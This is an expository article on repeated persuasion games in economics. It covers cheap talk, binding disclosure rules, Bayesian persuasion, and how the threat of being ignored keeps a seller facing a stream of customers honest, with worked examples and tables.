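# Repeated persuasion games with a hidden state and an accept-or-reject decision: equilibria, assumptions and human play

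## The game and the terms needed to analyse it

Persuasion games are models, mostly from economics, in which a sender knows a fact that a receiver needs to make a decision. The sender wants the same decision whatever the fact is, while the receiver wants the decision to depend on it. For example, an online seller knows whether the goods are any good and wants the sale either way, and a brokerage that advises clients on shares has reasons to recommend too many of them. In a repeated persuasion game, the sender does this many times, and his past conduct can affect whether a receiver believes him now. In the games treated here, the receiver can only accept or reject each offer.

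Best and Quigley (2017) write in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, an economic theory paper about a seller who faces a series of new customers, that "the cost of being caught lying today is being ignored tomorrow". Much of the theory is about how far the prospect of being ignored can keep a sender honest. The answer depends heavily on seemingly minor details, such as who can read the customers' reviews.

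### One round

Best and Quigley's seller and customer serve as the running example. A round goes as follows.

1. Chance draws the quality of the good. With probability 1/3 it is high, and the good is worth 3 to the customer. With probability 2/3 it is low, and the good is worth 1.
2. The seller sees the quality. The customer does not.
3. The seller sends the customer a message about it, "high" or "low".
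4. The customer reads the message and either buys at a price of 2 or declines.
5. Both collect their payoffs, and a customer who has bought leaves a public review.

The quality is the *state*, the hidden fact that determines whether the receiver gains by accepting. The seller earns 1 from every sale. The customer earns the value of the good minus the price, and neither earns anything without a sale.

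| State | Customer accepts | Customer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| High quality (probability 1/3) | seller 1, customer 1 | seller 0, customer 0 |
| Low quality (probability 2/3) | seller 1, customer −1 | seller 0, customer 0 |

The seller and the customer want the same decision in the top row and opposite decisions in the bottom row. The seller's preferred decision does not change, because it gives him a payoff of 1 in both rows, but the customer cannot tell which row she is in.

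Some games between an informed and an uninformed player are less hostile. The philosopher David Lewis used the example of the sexton who hung lanterns in a Boston church to tell Paul Revere how the British troops were coming. As Blume, Lai and Lim explain in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017), the sexton and Revere gain from exactly the same outcomes, so the sexton has no motive to mislead. In the 1982 model that most later work builds on, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the sender a moderate bias. He wants the receiver to overestimate the hidden state, but only somewhat, so some information still gets through. The seller's bias in the running example is not moderate, because he prefers the same outcome whatever the quality.

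These rules simplify the game in two ways. The price is fixed at 2, so the seller cannot signal quality through it. His payoff also includes no shame at lying, an omission that matters when real people play the seller. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that theories of this kind leave out the moral and psychological motives that affect communication, and they cite Adam Smith on the shame of violating the truth.

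### The acceptance threshold and Bayes' rule

Write μ for the probability that the customer gives to high quality at the moment she decides. Buying then brings her 3 with probability μ and 1 with probability 1 − μ, and costs her 2:

3μ + 1(1 − μ) − 2 = 2μ − 1.

Declining gives her 0, so buying is at least as good when μ is 1/2 or more. Her *acceptance threshold* is therefore 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that she does what the sender prefers, so that they can work with 1/2 itself instead of a number slightly above it.

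Before any message arrives, the customer's probability is the *prior*, 1/3. Buying on the prior alone would give her 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 on average, so she declines if she hears nothing or only an uninformative message. The seller makes a sale only if something raises the customer's probability to at least 1/2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which language models and people play bargaining and persuasion games, sets the price at 1 and the value of a bad product at 0. If a good product is worth *v*, the threshold is 1/*v*. The values of *v* run from 1.2 to 4, so buyers need to be between 25 and 83 per cent sure that the product is good before buying makes sense. The amount of money at stake doesn't change the threshold, since it scales gains and losses alike. In some games the receiver also loses by wrongly rejecting. In *Bayesian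 Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. The judge gains 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so her threshold for convicting is again 1/2. Her prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

Bayes' rule gives the step from the prior to the *posterior*, the probability after the message. Suppose the customer knows that the seller always sends "high" when the quality is high, and that when it is low he sends "high" one time in four and "low" otherwise. Out of 300 goods, 100 on average have high quality, and all of these get the message "high". Of the 200 with low quality, 50 get it too. So 150 goods carry the message, 100 of them deserve it, and the posterior is 100/150, or 2/3. In symbols,

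Pr(high quality | "high") = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) = 2/3.

That clears the threshold, so she buys. If the seller had lied about three in four of his bad goods, 250 goods would carry the message, the posterior would be 100/250, or 0.4, and she would decline. The message is worded the same in both cases, but the seller follows a different rule for sending it.

Under the one-in-four rule only bad goods get the message "low", so it lowers her belief that the quality is high to 0. Each message arrives half the time, and the average of 2/3 and 0 is 1/3, her prior. A Bayesian receiver's posteriors must average to her prior whatever rule the sender uses, so he can push some of them over the threshold only by lowering others.

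### Equilibrium

The calculation above assumed that the customer knows how often the seller lies. In the usual game nobody tells her, so the theory uses equilibrium to specify her belief about his rule.

A *strategy* specifies what a player will do in every situation that could come up. A set of strategies, one per player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In a single round, an honest seller and a trusting customer are not in Nash equilibrium, because a seller whose good is bad would gain 1 by lying.

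In games with hidden facts, the customer's choice depends on her beliefs, so the definition of equilibrium has to include them. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, defines a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* as a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions. First, at every point in the game, the players' strategies for the rest of it must be best responses to each other, given the beliefs. Second, the beliefs must follow from the evidence by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, assuming everyone plays the equilibrium strategies. From here on, *equilibrium* has this meaning unless a source uses another.

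The clause "wherever Bayes' rule applies" is needed because the rule sometimes gives no answer. Suppose the seller's strategy is to send "high" every time, but the customer reads "low". That message has zero probability under his strategy, so the formula divides zero by zero. Her belief can then be anything that does not contradict the rule, and the analyst has to choose it. Rasmusen gives examples from other games where an odd choice of such beliefs supports an odd equilibrium. According to Blume and colleagues, this is not a problem in a single round of talk, because the receiver can always treat a surprising message as she would treat a familiar one, so the same outcomes survive. The first condition matters more when the game is repeated. Customers may threaten to stop listening to a seller after a bad review, but the threat is credible only if not listening really is their best choice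 when the bad review comes. It can be, because there is always an equilibrium, called *babbling*, in which the messages have no connection with the state and the receiver ignores them.

Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium neither selects one as the prediction nor explains how players would reach one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats economic equilibria, like those in mechanics, as tools for analysis that we need not expect to observe undisturbed. Whether people in a laboratory or a market end up near an equilibrium is an empirical question.

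### Cheap talk, commitment and evidence

So far the seller's message has been *cheap talk*, meaning that it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can be false. The seller chooses whether to say "high" or "low" after he has seen the good.

Under *commitment* the sender chooses a binding rule before he learns the state. The review *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves. The sender picks a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver sees that rule. Chance then draws the state, the rule produces a message, and the receiver acts on it. The seller with the one-in-four rule would be in this position if he gave the rule to a machine, showed the customer the settings and could not change them once the good came in. The receiver can then apply Bayes' rule using probabilities she has seen. In cheap talk, by contrast,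 the sender's rule exists only in the analysis of equilibrium, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes in comparing the two models.

Kamenica gives more ordinary examples of commitment than a machine of this sort. A school that publishes its grading policy has committed itself in the relevant sense, since employers know how ability maps into grades. A prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law obliges him to disclose whatever turns up in the defendant's favour. Reputation may also work this way, since a seller who has to face customers again next week may behave as if he had committed himself. Whether repetition has the same effect as commitment is one of the main questions in the theory.

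*Evidence* restricts which messages the sender can send. He may choose what to show, but he cannot make it up. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses a strict version in an experiment. The sender can send the message "high" only when the state is high and "low" only when it is low, but he can send a blank in either state. Evidence in a looser sense need not settle the state. For example, a sender might show a genuine glowing review of a hotel that most guests disliked.

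Fréchette and colleagues fit the three kinds of message into one game. The sender first announces a rule in public, then learns the state and may revise the rule in private. The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revised one with probability 1 − ρ. If ρ is 1, the sender is fully committed to the announced rule. If ρ is 0, the announcement does not bind the sender. The game is then cheap talk when messages are unrestricted, and disclosure with evidence when the restriction on messages applies. Values of ρ between 0 and 1 describe a sender who is only partly committed to the announced rule.

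### What changes when the game repeats

In the running example, chance draws the quality independently each round, so the eleventh customer starts from a prior of 1/3 even if the previous ten goods were all excellent. Old reviews therefore give her no direct information about the current good, but she can compare them with the seller's old messages to judge how the seller chooses what to say. Reviews also matter because the seller knows that later customers will read them.

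Another family of models keeps a single state throughout. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied two players who repeat one fixed game forever, when only one of them knows which game it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow, who built on their mathematics, point out that the players in this setting do not observe their payoffs, since a payoff might reveal which game it is. More recently, *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) analysed a sender who gradually learns about one product and plans what to reveal in each period to get it adopted. In these models every message is about the same state, so beliefs accumulate. When the state is drawn afresh each round, beliefs about it start again, but the sender's reputation can carry over. The rest of the discussion mainly concerns fresh draws.

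The term "repeated game" still covers several games, which differ first in length. The rounds may stop at a date both players know, or go on indefinitely. In an endless game, theorists use a *discount factor*, written δ, for the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a sale ten rounds from now counts for about 0.35 of a sale today, and a sale in every round for ever is worth 10 sales today. A seller with a δ near 1 has much to lose from a ruined reputation, and this loss shrinks to almost nothing as δ approaches 0. A seller also has little reason to protect a reputation in the last round of a game with a known end, since there are no later customers to lose. Experimenters cannot run endless games, and Shapira and colleagues use "infinite" for a long game whose end the players do not know.

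The set of equilibria also depends on whether the receiver stays for more than one round. A *short-run* receiver plays one round and leaves, so she buys only if her posterior reaches the threshold in that round. If the seller cheats her, only later customers can punish the seller. A *long-run* receiver plays every round and cares about her total payoff. She can punish the seller herself, and she might also accept a poor purchase now to get better information later. In the two-state, two-message game of *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a single round has only one equilibrium outcome, and both players would be better off with honest messages that the receiver believed. When the same two players repeat the game forever and are patient enough, honesty can be part of an equilibrium.

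Both kinds of punishment depend on the *record*, which is whatever a receiver can see of past messages, decisions and outcomes. In the running example, customers see all past messages and reviews. Shapira and colleagues instead show each of their one-round buyers two percentages, the share of past rounds that ended in a purchase and the share in which the buyer got a bad product. A record can be complete and still inaccurate. Best and Quigley let each review match the true quality with probability *p*, which is above 1/2 and at most 1, and they call this accuracy *monitoring*. At *p* = 0.9, one in ten customers who bought a good product from an honest seller leaves a bad review. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) studies the extreme case in which the receiver never learns whether past messages were true and sees only their frequencies. These can still reveal a dishonest seller,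 for example one who says "high" nine times in ten when only a third of his goods are high quality. The paper finds that repetition then helps the sender compared with a single round. Earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, found that repetition could not give the sender his commitment payoff unless a single round already did. The choice of equilibrium concept can thus matter as much as the choice of record.

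Models also differ in what the players know at the outset. In the running example, the customer knows the prior, the price, and that the seller wants the sale regardless of quality. Shapira and colleagues sometimes don't tell the seller how much the buyer values a good product, so he has to guess her threshold. Letting the customer be unsure of the seller's motives changes the game more. If she thinks there is even a small chance that he always tells the truth, she can use the record to learn about his honesty, which stays fixed while the quality of his goods changes from round to round. A seller who doesn't always tell the truth may then benefit from imitating one who does.

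## A single round: why messages are not believed and what commitment adds

A seller with no past and no later customers cannot gain or lose a reputation. In the running example, such a seller makes no sales if his messages are cheap talk, but he would sell two goods out of three if he could bind himself to a rule in advance.

### Every cheap-talk equilibrium pays the same as babbling

Let *a*(*m*) be the probability that the customer buys after reading message *m*. The seller earns 1 from a sale and nothing otherwise, so his expected payoff from sending *m* is *a*(*m*), whether his good is excellent or worthless. In equilibrium, he therefore sends only messages that lead to a sale with the highest probability, *a\**.

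The customer's beliefs now determine *a\**. Her posteriors average to her prior, so they cannot all lie above it or all lie below it.

Suppose the prior is below the acceptance threshold, as 1/3 is below 1/2. At least one message the seller sends must leave the buyer's posterior at 1/3 or lower. She declines after that message, and since all his messages are equally likely to lead to a purchase, *a\** is 0. She never buys, and both earn nothing.

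Suppose instead that the prior is above the threshold, say 2/3. At least one message must leave the customer's posterior at 2/3 or higher, and she certainly buys after that message. So *a\** is 1, and she buys everything, including bad goods. Her average payoff is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. If the seller were honest and she believed the messages, she would buy only the good ones and get 2/3. The lack of credible messages therefore hurts only the customer when the prior is high, but it hurts both players at the low prior of the running example, where honest messages that she believed would bring each of them 1/3 a round.

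The remaining case is a prior of exactly 1/2. She would certainly buy after a message that raised her belief and certainly not buy after one that lowered it, so no message can change her belief. She is indifferent because she earns 0 on average whether she buys or not.

Messages can carry some information in equilibrium, but they don't change the payoffs. In the earlier example, the seller lies about three in four of his bad goods. Hearing "high" raises the customer's belief that the good is high quality only to 0.4, so she declines, as she does after "low". The seller therefore has no reason to change what he does, and this is an equilibrium even though his messages are informative. Shapira and colleagues write that their persuasion game admits only a babbling equilibrium; more exactly, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as babbling.

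Uncertainty about the customer's threshold does not help the seller either. If thresholds vary over the whole range from 0 to 1 and he cannot see hers, a higher posterior always means a higher chance of a sale. All his messages must give the same chance of a sale, so they must all produce the same posterior. That posterior can only be the prior, so the customer learns nothing from his messages.

### Why a second option can help

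The step about equal payoffs holds well beyond this game. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) prove in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a sender who cares only about what the receiver does must get the same payoff from every message he uses. They find that neither side can do better than with no information when there is a single proposal to pass or drop, but that at least one side sometimes can when there are two.

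In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, each with probability 1/2. The think tank gets 2 if she passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she passes neither. She passes a reform only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is the good one. Honest advice is not an equilibrium, because if she believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and one time in three when it is not. After that recommendation, the lawmaker's posterior is exactly 3/4, so she is indifferent between passing reform 2 and passing neither, and she can pass it half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth 1 to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to deviate. Its payoff is 1, compared with 0 if the lawmaker learns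 nothing. The think tank gains credibility by making its recommendation of reform 2 less convincing, until that recommendation is worth no more to it than recommending reform 1.

A seller with two goods can do something similar. In an example from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, each good's value to the buyer is a random number between 0 and 1. The value of buying nothing is also a random number between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. If the seller reports which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He has no motive to lie, because he doesn't care which good she buys.

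It is unclear how robust these equilibria are. The think tank must randomise between its two messages when reform 1 is good and always send the same one when reform 2 is good, although it is indifferent between them in both cases. As Wolitzky points out, small private preferences over the receiver's actions would probably determine which message such a sender picks, and the message would then no longer depend on the state. This problem does not arise in the accept-or-reject game with one good, because that game has no useful communication to disrupt.

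### A rule fixed in advance

The proof relies on the seller picking the best-selling message after seeing the good. A seller who has committed to a rule no longer does this, so his messages need not sell equally well.

Take the payoffs of Shapira and colleagues, with price 1, a good product worth *v* (more than 1), a bad one worth 0, and prior *p*. Let the seller recommend every good product, and recommend a bad one with probability *q*. He then makes a recommendation with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and the buyer's posterior after it is

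*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

She accepts if this is at least 1/*v*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*q* ≤ *p*(*v* − 1). Every increase in *q* brings more sales as long as she goes on accepting. So the seller raises *q* until she is only just willing, or until he recommends everything:

*q* = min{*p*(*v* − 1)/(1 − *p*), 1}.

Total sales are *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which comes to min{*pv*, 1}.

No other rule sells more. Suppose the buyer accepts a share *A* of all products. She accepts only when the chance of good quality is at least 1/*v*, so at least a share *A*/*v* of all products must be both good and accepted. Only a share *p* are good, so *A*/*v* ≤ *p*, and *A* cannot exceed *pv*.

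Subtracting 1 from the price and both values lets us apply the formula to the running example without changing any gain or loss. The price becomes 1, *v* is 2 and *p* is 1/3, so *q* is 1/2. Out of 300 goods, the seller recommends the 100 good ones and 100 of the 200 bad ones. The customer knows this, so is exactly 50 per cent sure that a recommended item is good, and buys it.

| One round of the running example | Sales per round (also the seller's payoff) | Customer's payoff |
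|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, any equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful messages that the customer believes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The seller's best binding rule | 2/3 | 0 |

The payoffs in each of the last two rows add up to 2/3, because selling a bad good only moves 1 from the customer to the seller. The best rule gives the seller everything the customer would gain under honesty, but leaves the customer no worse off than under cheap talk.

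Kamenica and Gentzkow solved the general problem, and the prosecutor in their example uses the same strategy as the seller. With a prior of 0.3 for guilt, he designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone. She is certain of innocence when she acquits and exactly indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. The prosecutor gains nothing from leaving doubt in an acquittal or from making her more confident than a conviction requires, so he does neither.

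The gain from commitment can be large even when most products are good. In one setting in Shapira and colleagues' benchmark, *p* = 0.8 and *v* = 1.2, which puts the threshold at 83 per cent. Under cheap talk a rational buyer declines every product, even though four in five are worth having. With a binding rule the seller recommends every good product and 80 per cent of the bad ones, and sells 96 per cent of all products.

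### The concave envelope

The same solution can be read off a graph, by a method that goes back to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games. The horizontal axis shows the customer's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the seller's payoff. The payoff is a step function, equal to 0 for posteriors below 1/2 and 1 for posteriors of 1/2 or more. At the prior of 1/3, the payoff is 0.

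A binding rule splits the prior into several posteriors that average back to it. If there are two, the seller's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points of the graph. Truth-telling joins the point at posterior 0, height 0, to the point at posterior 1, height 1, and this line has height 1/3 at the prior of 1/3. The line from posterior 0 to the edge of the step, at posterior 1/2 and height 1, is steeper and has height 2/3 at the prior. No line between two points of the graph is higher there. Taking the greatest height at each prior gives the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to the edge of the step and is flat afterwards. Its height at the prior is the most that a committed sender can get.

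Cheap talk also lets the sender join points, but Lipnowski and Ravid show that they must be of equal height, because all his messages must give him the same payoff. Every flat line at height 1 lies to the right of 1/2, so none passes over 1/3. The highest payoff that flat lines can reach at each prior is the *quasiconcave envelope*, which for a single step is the step itself. The gap between this and the concave envelope is the value of commitment, which is 2/3 at a prior of 1/3 and zero once the prior reaches 1/2. More generally, Lipnowski and Ravid prove that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, either cheap talk already gets the sender the best outcome he could hope for or he would strictly gain from commitment.

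### What the commitment result needs

The figure of 2/3 depends on the customer sharing the seller's prior, knowing his rule, updating exactly by Bayes' rule and buying when she is indifferent. The seller's best rule leaves her exactly indifferent when he recommends buying, so a small departure from any of these conditions can make her refuse.

The outcome depends on the customer's prior. If she believes that 30 per cent of goods are of high quality, the seller's rule of recommending one bad good in two raises her belief only to 0.46, short of the 0.5 she needs to buy. She declines every recommendation, and his sales fall from 2/3 to zero. If she believes the share is 40 per cent, the seller can recommend two bad goods in three and she will still buy. With a true share of 1/3, she then loses 1/9 a round on average.

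The customer must also know the rule. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, states that a fully rational target understands both the speaker's strategy and Bayes' rule. If the customer cannot see the rule, or the seller can quietly drop it, the game moves back towards cheap talk, and the change can be abrupt. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses the same partial commitment as in Fréchette and colleagues' game, where the announced rule binds only with probability ρ. In the running example, a seller who is free to choose always sends "high". At ρ = 3/4, this labels a quarter of the bad goods "high", so the announced rule can label only a third of bad goods "high", instead of half, to keep the overall rate at a half. At ρ = 1/2, the announced rule must be completely honest. For ρ between 1/2 and 1, sales stay at 2/3 and the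 customer's expected payoff stays at 0. Below 1/2, even an honest rule leaves too many bad goods labelled "high" for the customer to buy, and sales drop to zero.

With more than two actions, weaker commitment can help the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a political leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm can invest a lot, a little or not at all. Under full commitment, the leader chooses a vague report, and the firm earns an expected profit of 1/4, no more than it would with no report. If the leader can tamper with the report one time in three, only a fully revealing report can persuade the firm to invest a lot, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the leader can tamper any more often than that, the leader does best to reveal nothing.

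Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker commitment can give the same equilibrium outcomes as full commitment. The sender may look at the result privately and withhold some or all of it, as long as the receiver knows which test was run and the sender cannot falsify what he reports.

Exact updating is hard for real buyers. If a customer moves only half as far from her prior as Bayes' rule requires, the seller needs a message that would take a Bayesian to 2/3 in order to bring her to 1/2, so he can recommend only a quarter of the bad goods. He sells half of his goods, and she gains 1/6 a round because of her caution. If a customer instead takes "high" at face value, the seller sends it every time and sells everything, and she loses 1/3 a round. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that evidence of persuasion systematically harming receivers may mean that they are not fully rational, since a Bayesian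 who knows the rule can always ignore the message.

The tie at exactly 1/2 hardly matters if the customer is perfectly rational. If she declines when indifferent, the seller can recommend 49 per cent of his bad goods instead of 50 and lose almost nothing. But if he stays at 50 per cent and she tosses a coin, his sales halve to 1/3, the same as if he were honest.

A seller who does not know a customer's threshold has a reason to leave her some profit. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2011) describes a trade-off between how often a sender recommends and how convincing each recommendation is. Suppose half of the customers need a posterior of 1/2 and the other half need 2/3. If the seller recommends half of the bad goods, only the customers with the lower threshold buy, and total sales are 1/3. If the seller recommends a quarter of the bad goods, everybody buys, and total sales are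 1/2. The seller lies less in the second case, and the customers with the lower threshold make a profit.

### Partly shared interests

The sender's bias in the model of Crawford and Sobel is moderate, and its size determines how much information gets through without any commitment.

In the standard version, the state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver answers with a number of her own. She wants her number to match the state, while the sender wants it to equal the state plus *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between the receiver's number and the number that player wanted.

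When *b* = 0.1, full honesty fails, since a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. But he can credibly report whether the state lies below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". A sender who saw 0.1 would like her to choose 0.2. Exaggerating would get him 0.65, which is much too high, so he tells the truth. The cut-off has to be at 0.3 because a sender who saw 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, while one who saw a higher state prefers 0.65.

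Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. In the standard version each interval is longer than the one before by 4*b*, so the number of intervals that fit between 0 and 1 depends on the bias *b*. Two intervals are possible only if the bias is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling remains. The sender can therefore convey more information when his interests are closer to the receiver's. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this need not hold under commitment, because a sender can reveal less and still persuade a receiver who already leans his way.

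Crawford and Sobel's sender tells the truth about a low state because exaggerating would lead the receiver to choose a higher action than he wants. The seller in the running example has no such limit, since he wants to sell every good, however bad. To be honest, he would need to face a cost only when he passes off a bad good as a good one. If each such sale cost him at least 1, for example in refunds, there would be an equilibrium even in a single round in which he reports honestly and the customer believes him. In a repeated game, the prospect of losing later sales can deter him as a refund would.

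## A new receiver each round who sees the whole record

Best and Quigley analyse a game in which one seller stays for ever and a new short-run customer arrives each round and reads all the old messages and reviews. The seller still has to raise the customer's belief to 1/2 before she buys, but unlike in a single round, she can base that belief on his record. Future customers can therefore stop believing a seller who lies, which can hurt him as much as a refund would.

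### Honesty backed by the threat of disbelief

If reviews are always right, the seller and customers could use the following strategies. The seller says "high" for high-quality goods and "low" for low-quality ones. Customers buy after "high" as long as the record shows no bad review of a good he called "high". Once such a review appears, the seller says "high" regardless of quality, and every later customer ignores him.

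A customer who sees a clean record knows that "high" means high quality, so she gains 1 by buying. If the record is stained, she expects to hear "high" regardless of quality, so her belief stays at 1/3 and she declines. The threat is credible because babbling is an equilibrium of a single round, so babbling in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The seller has no reason to misdescribe a good product. With a bad one he can say "high", earn 1 now and earn nothing ever after. Or he can say "low", earn nothing now and go on collecting an honest seller's income, which averages 1/3 a round. From today's point of view that income is worth

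δ/3 + δ²/3 + δ³/3 + … = δ / (3(1 − δ)).

Honesty is worthwhile if this is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 3/4. Best and Quigley derive the condition in their January 2017 draft, where a construction firm brings projects to a succession of mayors. The condition is not very demanding, since at δ = 3/4 a sale five rounds away counts for less than a quarter of a sale today.

The condition depends on the prior. If a share *p* of products is good, the same calculation gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*). With one good product in ten, δ must be at least about 0.91, because an honest seller then makes few sales and has little to lose. Disbelief hurts the seller only if an uninformed customer would decline. If two in three products were good, a seller whom everyone ignored would sell everything, so the threat would disappear.

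If the seller is more patient than he must be for permanent punishment to deter lying, a temporary punishment also works. Seven rounds of babbling are enough at δ = 0.8, and four are enough at δ = 0.9, after which customers can start believing him again. As long as reviews are accurate, the length of the punishment doesn't affect what anyone earns, because the seller never lies and so is never punished.

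This assumes that later customers see the record. In their discussion of fake news, Best and Quigley treat obscure outlets, whose past accuracy hardly anyone can check, as senders with a low δ and little credibility to lose.

### When honest sellers get bad reviews

Real reviews contain mistakes. Let *r* be the probability that a review is right, and suppose that a bad review after "high" costs the seller *D* in future income. If he says "high" about a bad product, he earns 1 and gets a bad review with probability *r*. To deter him, *rD* must be at least 1, so *D* must be at least 1/*r*. Less accurate reviews expose fewer lies, so the penalty for each exposed lie must be larger.

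The penalty also falls on honest sales. When the good is good and the seller says so, he earns 1 but still gets a bad review with probability 1 − *r*, which costs him (1 − *r*)/*r* on average. Only one good in three brings him anything, so his average payoff per round is

1/3 × (1 − (1 − *r*)/*r*) = (2*r* − 1)/(3*r*).

A harsher penalty would reduce this further without making him any more honest. Best and Quigley give the formula in their December 2017 working paper, and the other columns below follow from the same reasoning. The harshest penalty available is babbling forever, which reaches 1/*r* only if δ is at least 3/(2 + 2*r*). The last three columns describe a seller whose δ is very close to 1.

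| Accuracy of reviews, *r* | Penalty needed, 1/*r* | Lowest δ | Rounds of babbling per bad review | Rounds in which customers believe him | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 (never needed) | all | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 3.75 | 8 in 9 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 15 | 1 in 3 | 0.11 |

When the babbling needs to last a fractional number of rounds, players can use a public lottery to decide whether it lasts one round longer. The customers' average payoff equals the seller's, since each side gets 1/3 in a round of trust and nothing in a round of babbling.

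Economists call it *on-path punishment* when trust breaks down even though everyone has followed the equilibrium. The customers here know that the seller's strategy is honest, so when a bad review follows "high" they can infer that the reviewer made a mistake. They still stop listening, because both sides switch to babbling after a bad review and the best response to a babbling seller is to ignore him. If customers forgave every review they took for a mistake, the seller would start to lie.

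When every customer sees the whole record, the penalty of 1/*r* has to apply to each bad review separately, even though one bad review in fifty is weak evidence. If customers punished only a suspicious total, the seller could lie after a run of good reviews without triggering the punishment, and he would. The customer in that round would see the same record, expect the lie and decline. She believes him only if a lie in her own round would reduce his later payoff by at least 1.

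For this point Best and Quigley rely on *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994), which shows how to compute the payoffs that remain possible as δ approaches 1 when players may not see one another's actions. Fudenberg and Levine found that a long-run player's best payoff is generally higher when the others observe his actions. A rating that hides the individual reviews avoids the difficulty, because the customer can no longer tell when the seller has slack.

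### Why lying half the time earns no more

Even with perfect reviews, an honest seller earns 1/3 a round, half of what he would get from his best binding rule. He can follow that rule in the repeated game too, and customers will believe him, but he earns no more than he would by being honest.

To lie about half of his bad products, the seller must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth each time he gets one. Lying earns him 1 more today, so it must lose him exactly 1 in later sales. If the loss were smaller, he would lie every time and customers would stop buying, and if it were larger, he would never lie. The loss cancels the gain from each lie, so he earns only what he makes on his good products.

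For a very patient seller with accurate reviews, three rounds of babbling after a lie reduce his payoff by 1. If he lies more, he sells more in the rounds of trust, but there are fewer such rounds.

| Share of bad goods he calls "high" | Sales per round of trust | Rounds of trust | Seller's average payoff | Customers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| one in four | 1/2 | 2 in 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
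| one in two | 2/3 | 1 in 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

In their January 2017 draft, Best and Quigley call this alternation "trust cycles". They also give an argument that covers every equilibrium. In any equilibrium where the seller sometimes lies about bad goods, he is indifferent to how each toss of his coin lands. His expected payoff is therefore the same as if the coin came up "low" every time he had a bad good to describe. In that case he would never sell a bad good and would earn at most 1/3 a round, so his expected payoff is at most 1/3.

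The reasoning goes back to Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*. In their example, a long-run player chooses between two actions, U and D. If her opponent makes the move she wants, U earns her 4 and D earns her 2. Each opponent plays once, and will make that move only if the chance that she plays D is at least 1/2. By tossing a fair coin she could average 3. But in equilibrium she must be willing to play D, which earns her at most 2, so no equilibrium gives her more than 2, whatever her discount factor.

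The problem is that nobody else sees the coin. If opponents could check afterwards how it had landed, they could punish her only for disobeying it, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that she could then get 3 if she were patient enough. The cap also disappears if she does not discount at all and cares only about her long-run average. Opponents can then keep a running total of her payoffs, play along while she is at or below her target and punish her while she is above it. No finite stretch of rounds affects her average, so she loses nothing by playing D when the coin lands that way. With the coin unseen, the cap is 2 for every δ below 1 and jumps to 3 when she does not discount. The same scheme would give the seller 2/3 if he were indifferent to delay, but at δ = 0.999 he is still held to 1/3.

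### The general bound

Best and Quigley extend the argument to any number of states and actions in their December 2017 paper. They consider, for any rule for sending messages, the lowest single-round payoff to the sender among the messages the rule sends in each state. The rule's score is the average of these lowest payoffs over the states, weighted by prior probability. The highest score that any rule can reach is an upper bound on the sender's average payoff in every equilibrium of the repeated game. With perfect monitoring, a patient enough sender can attain this bound.

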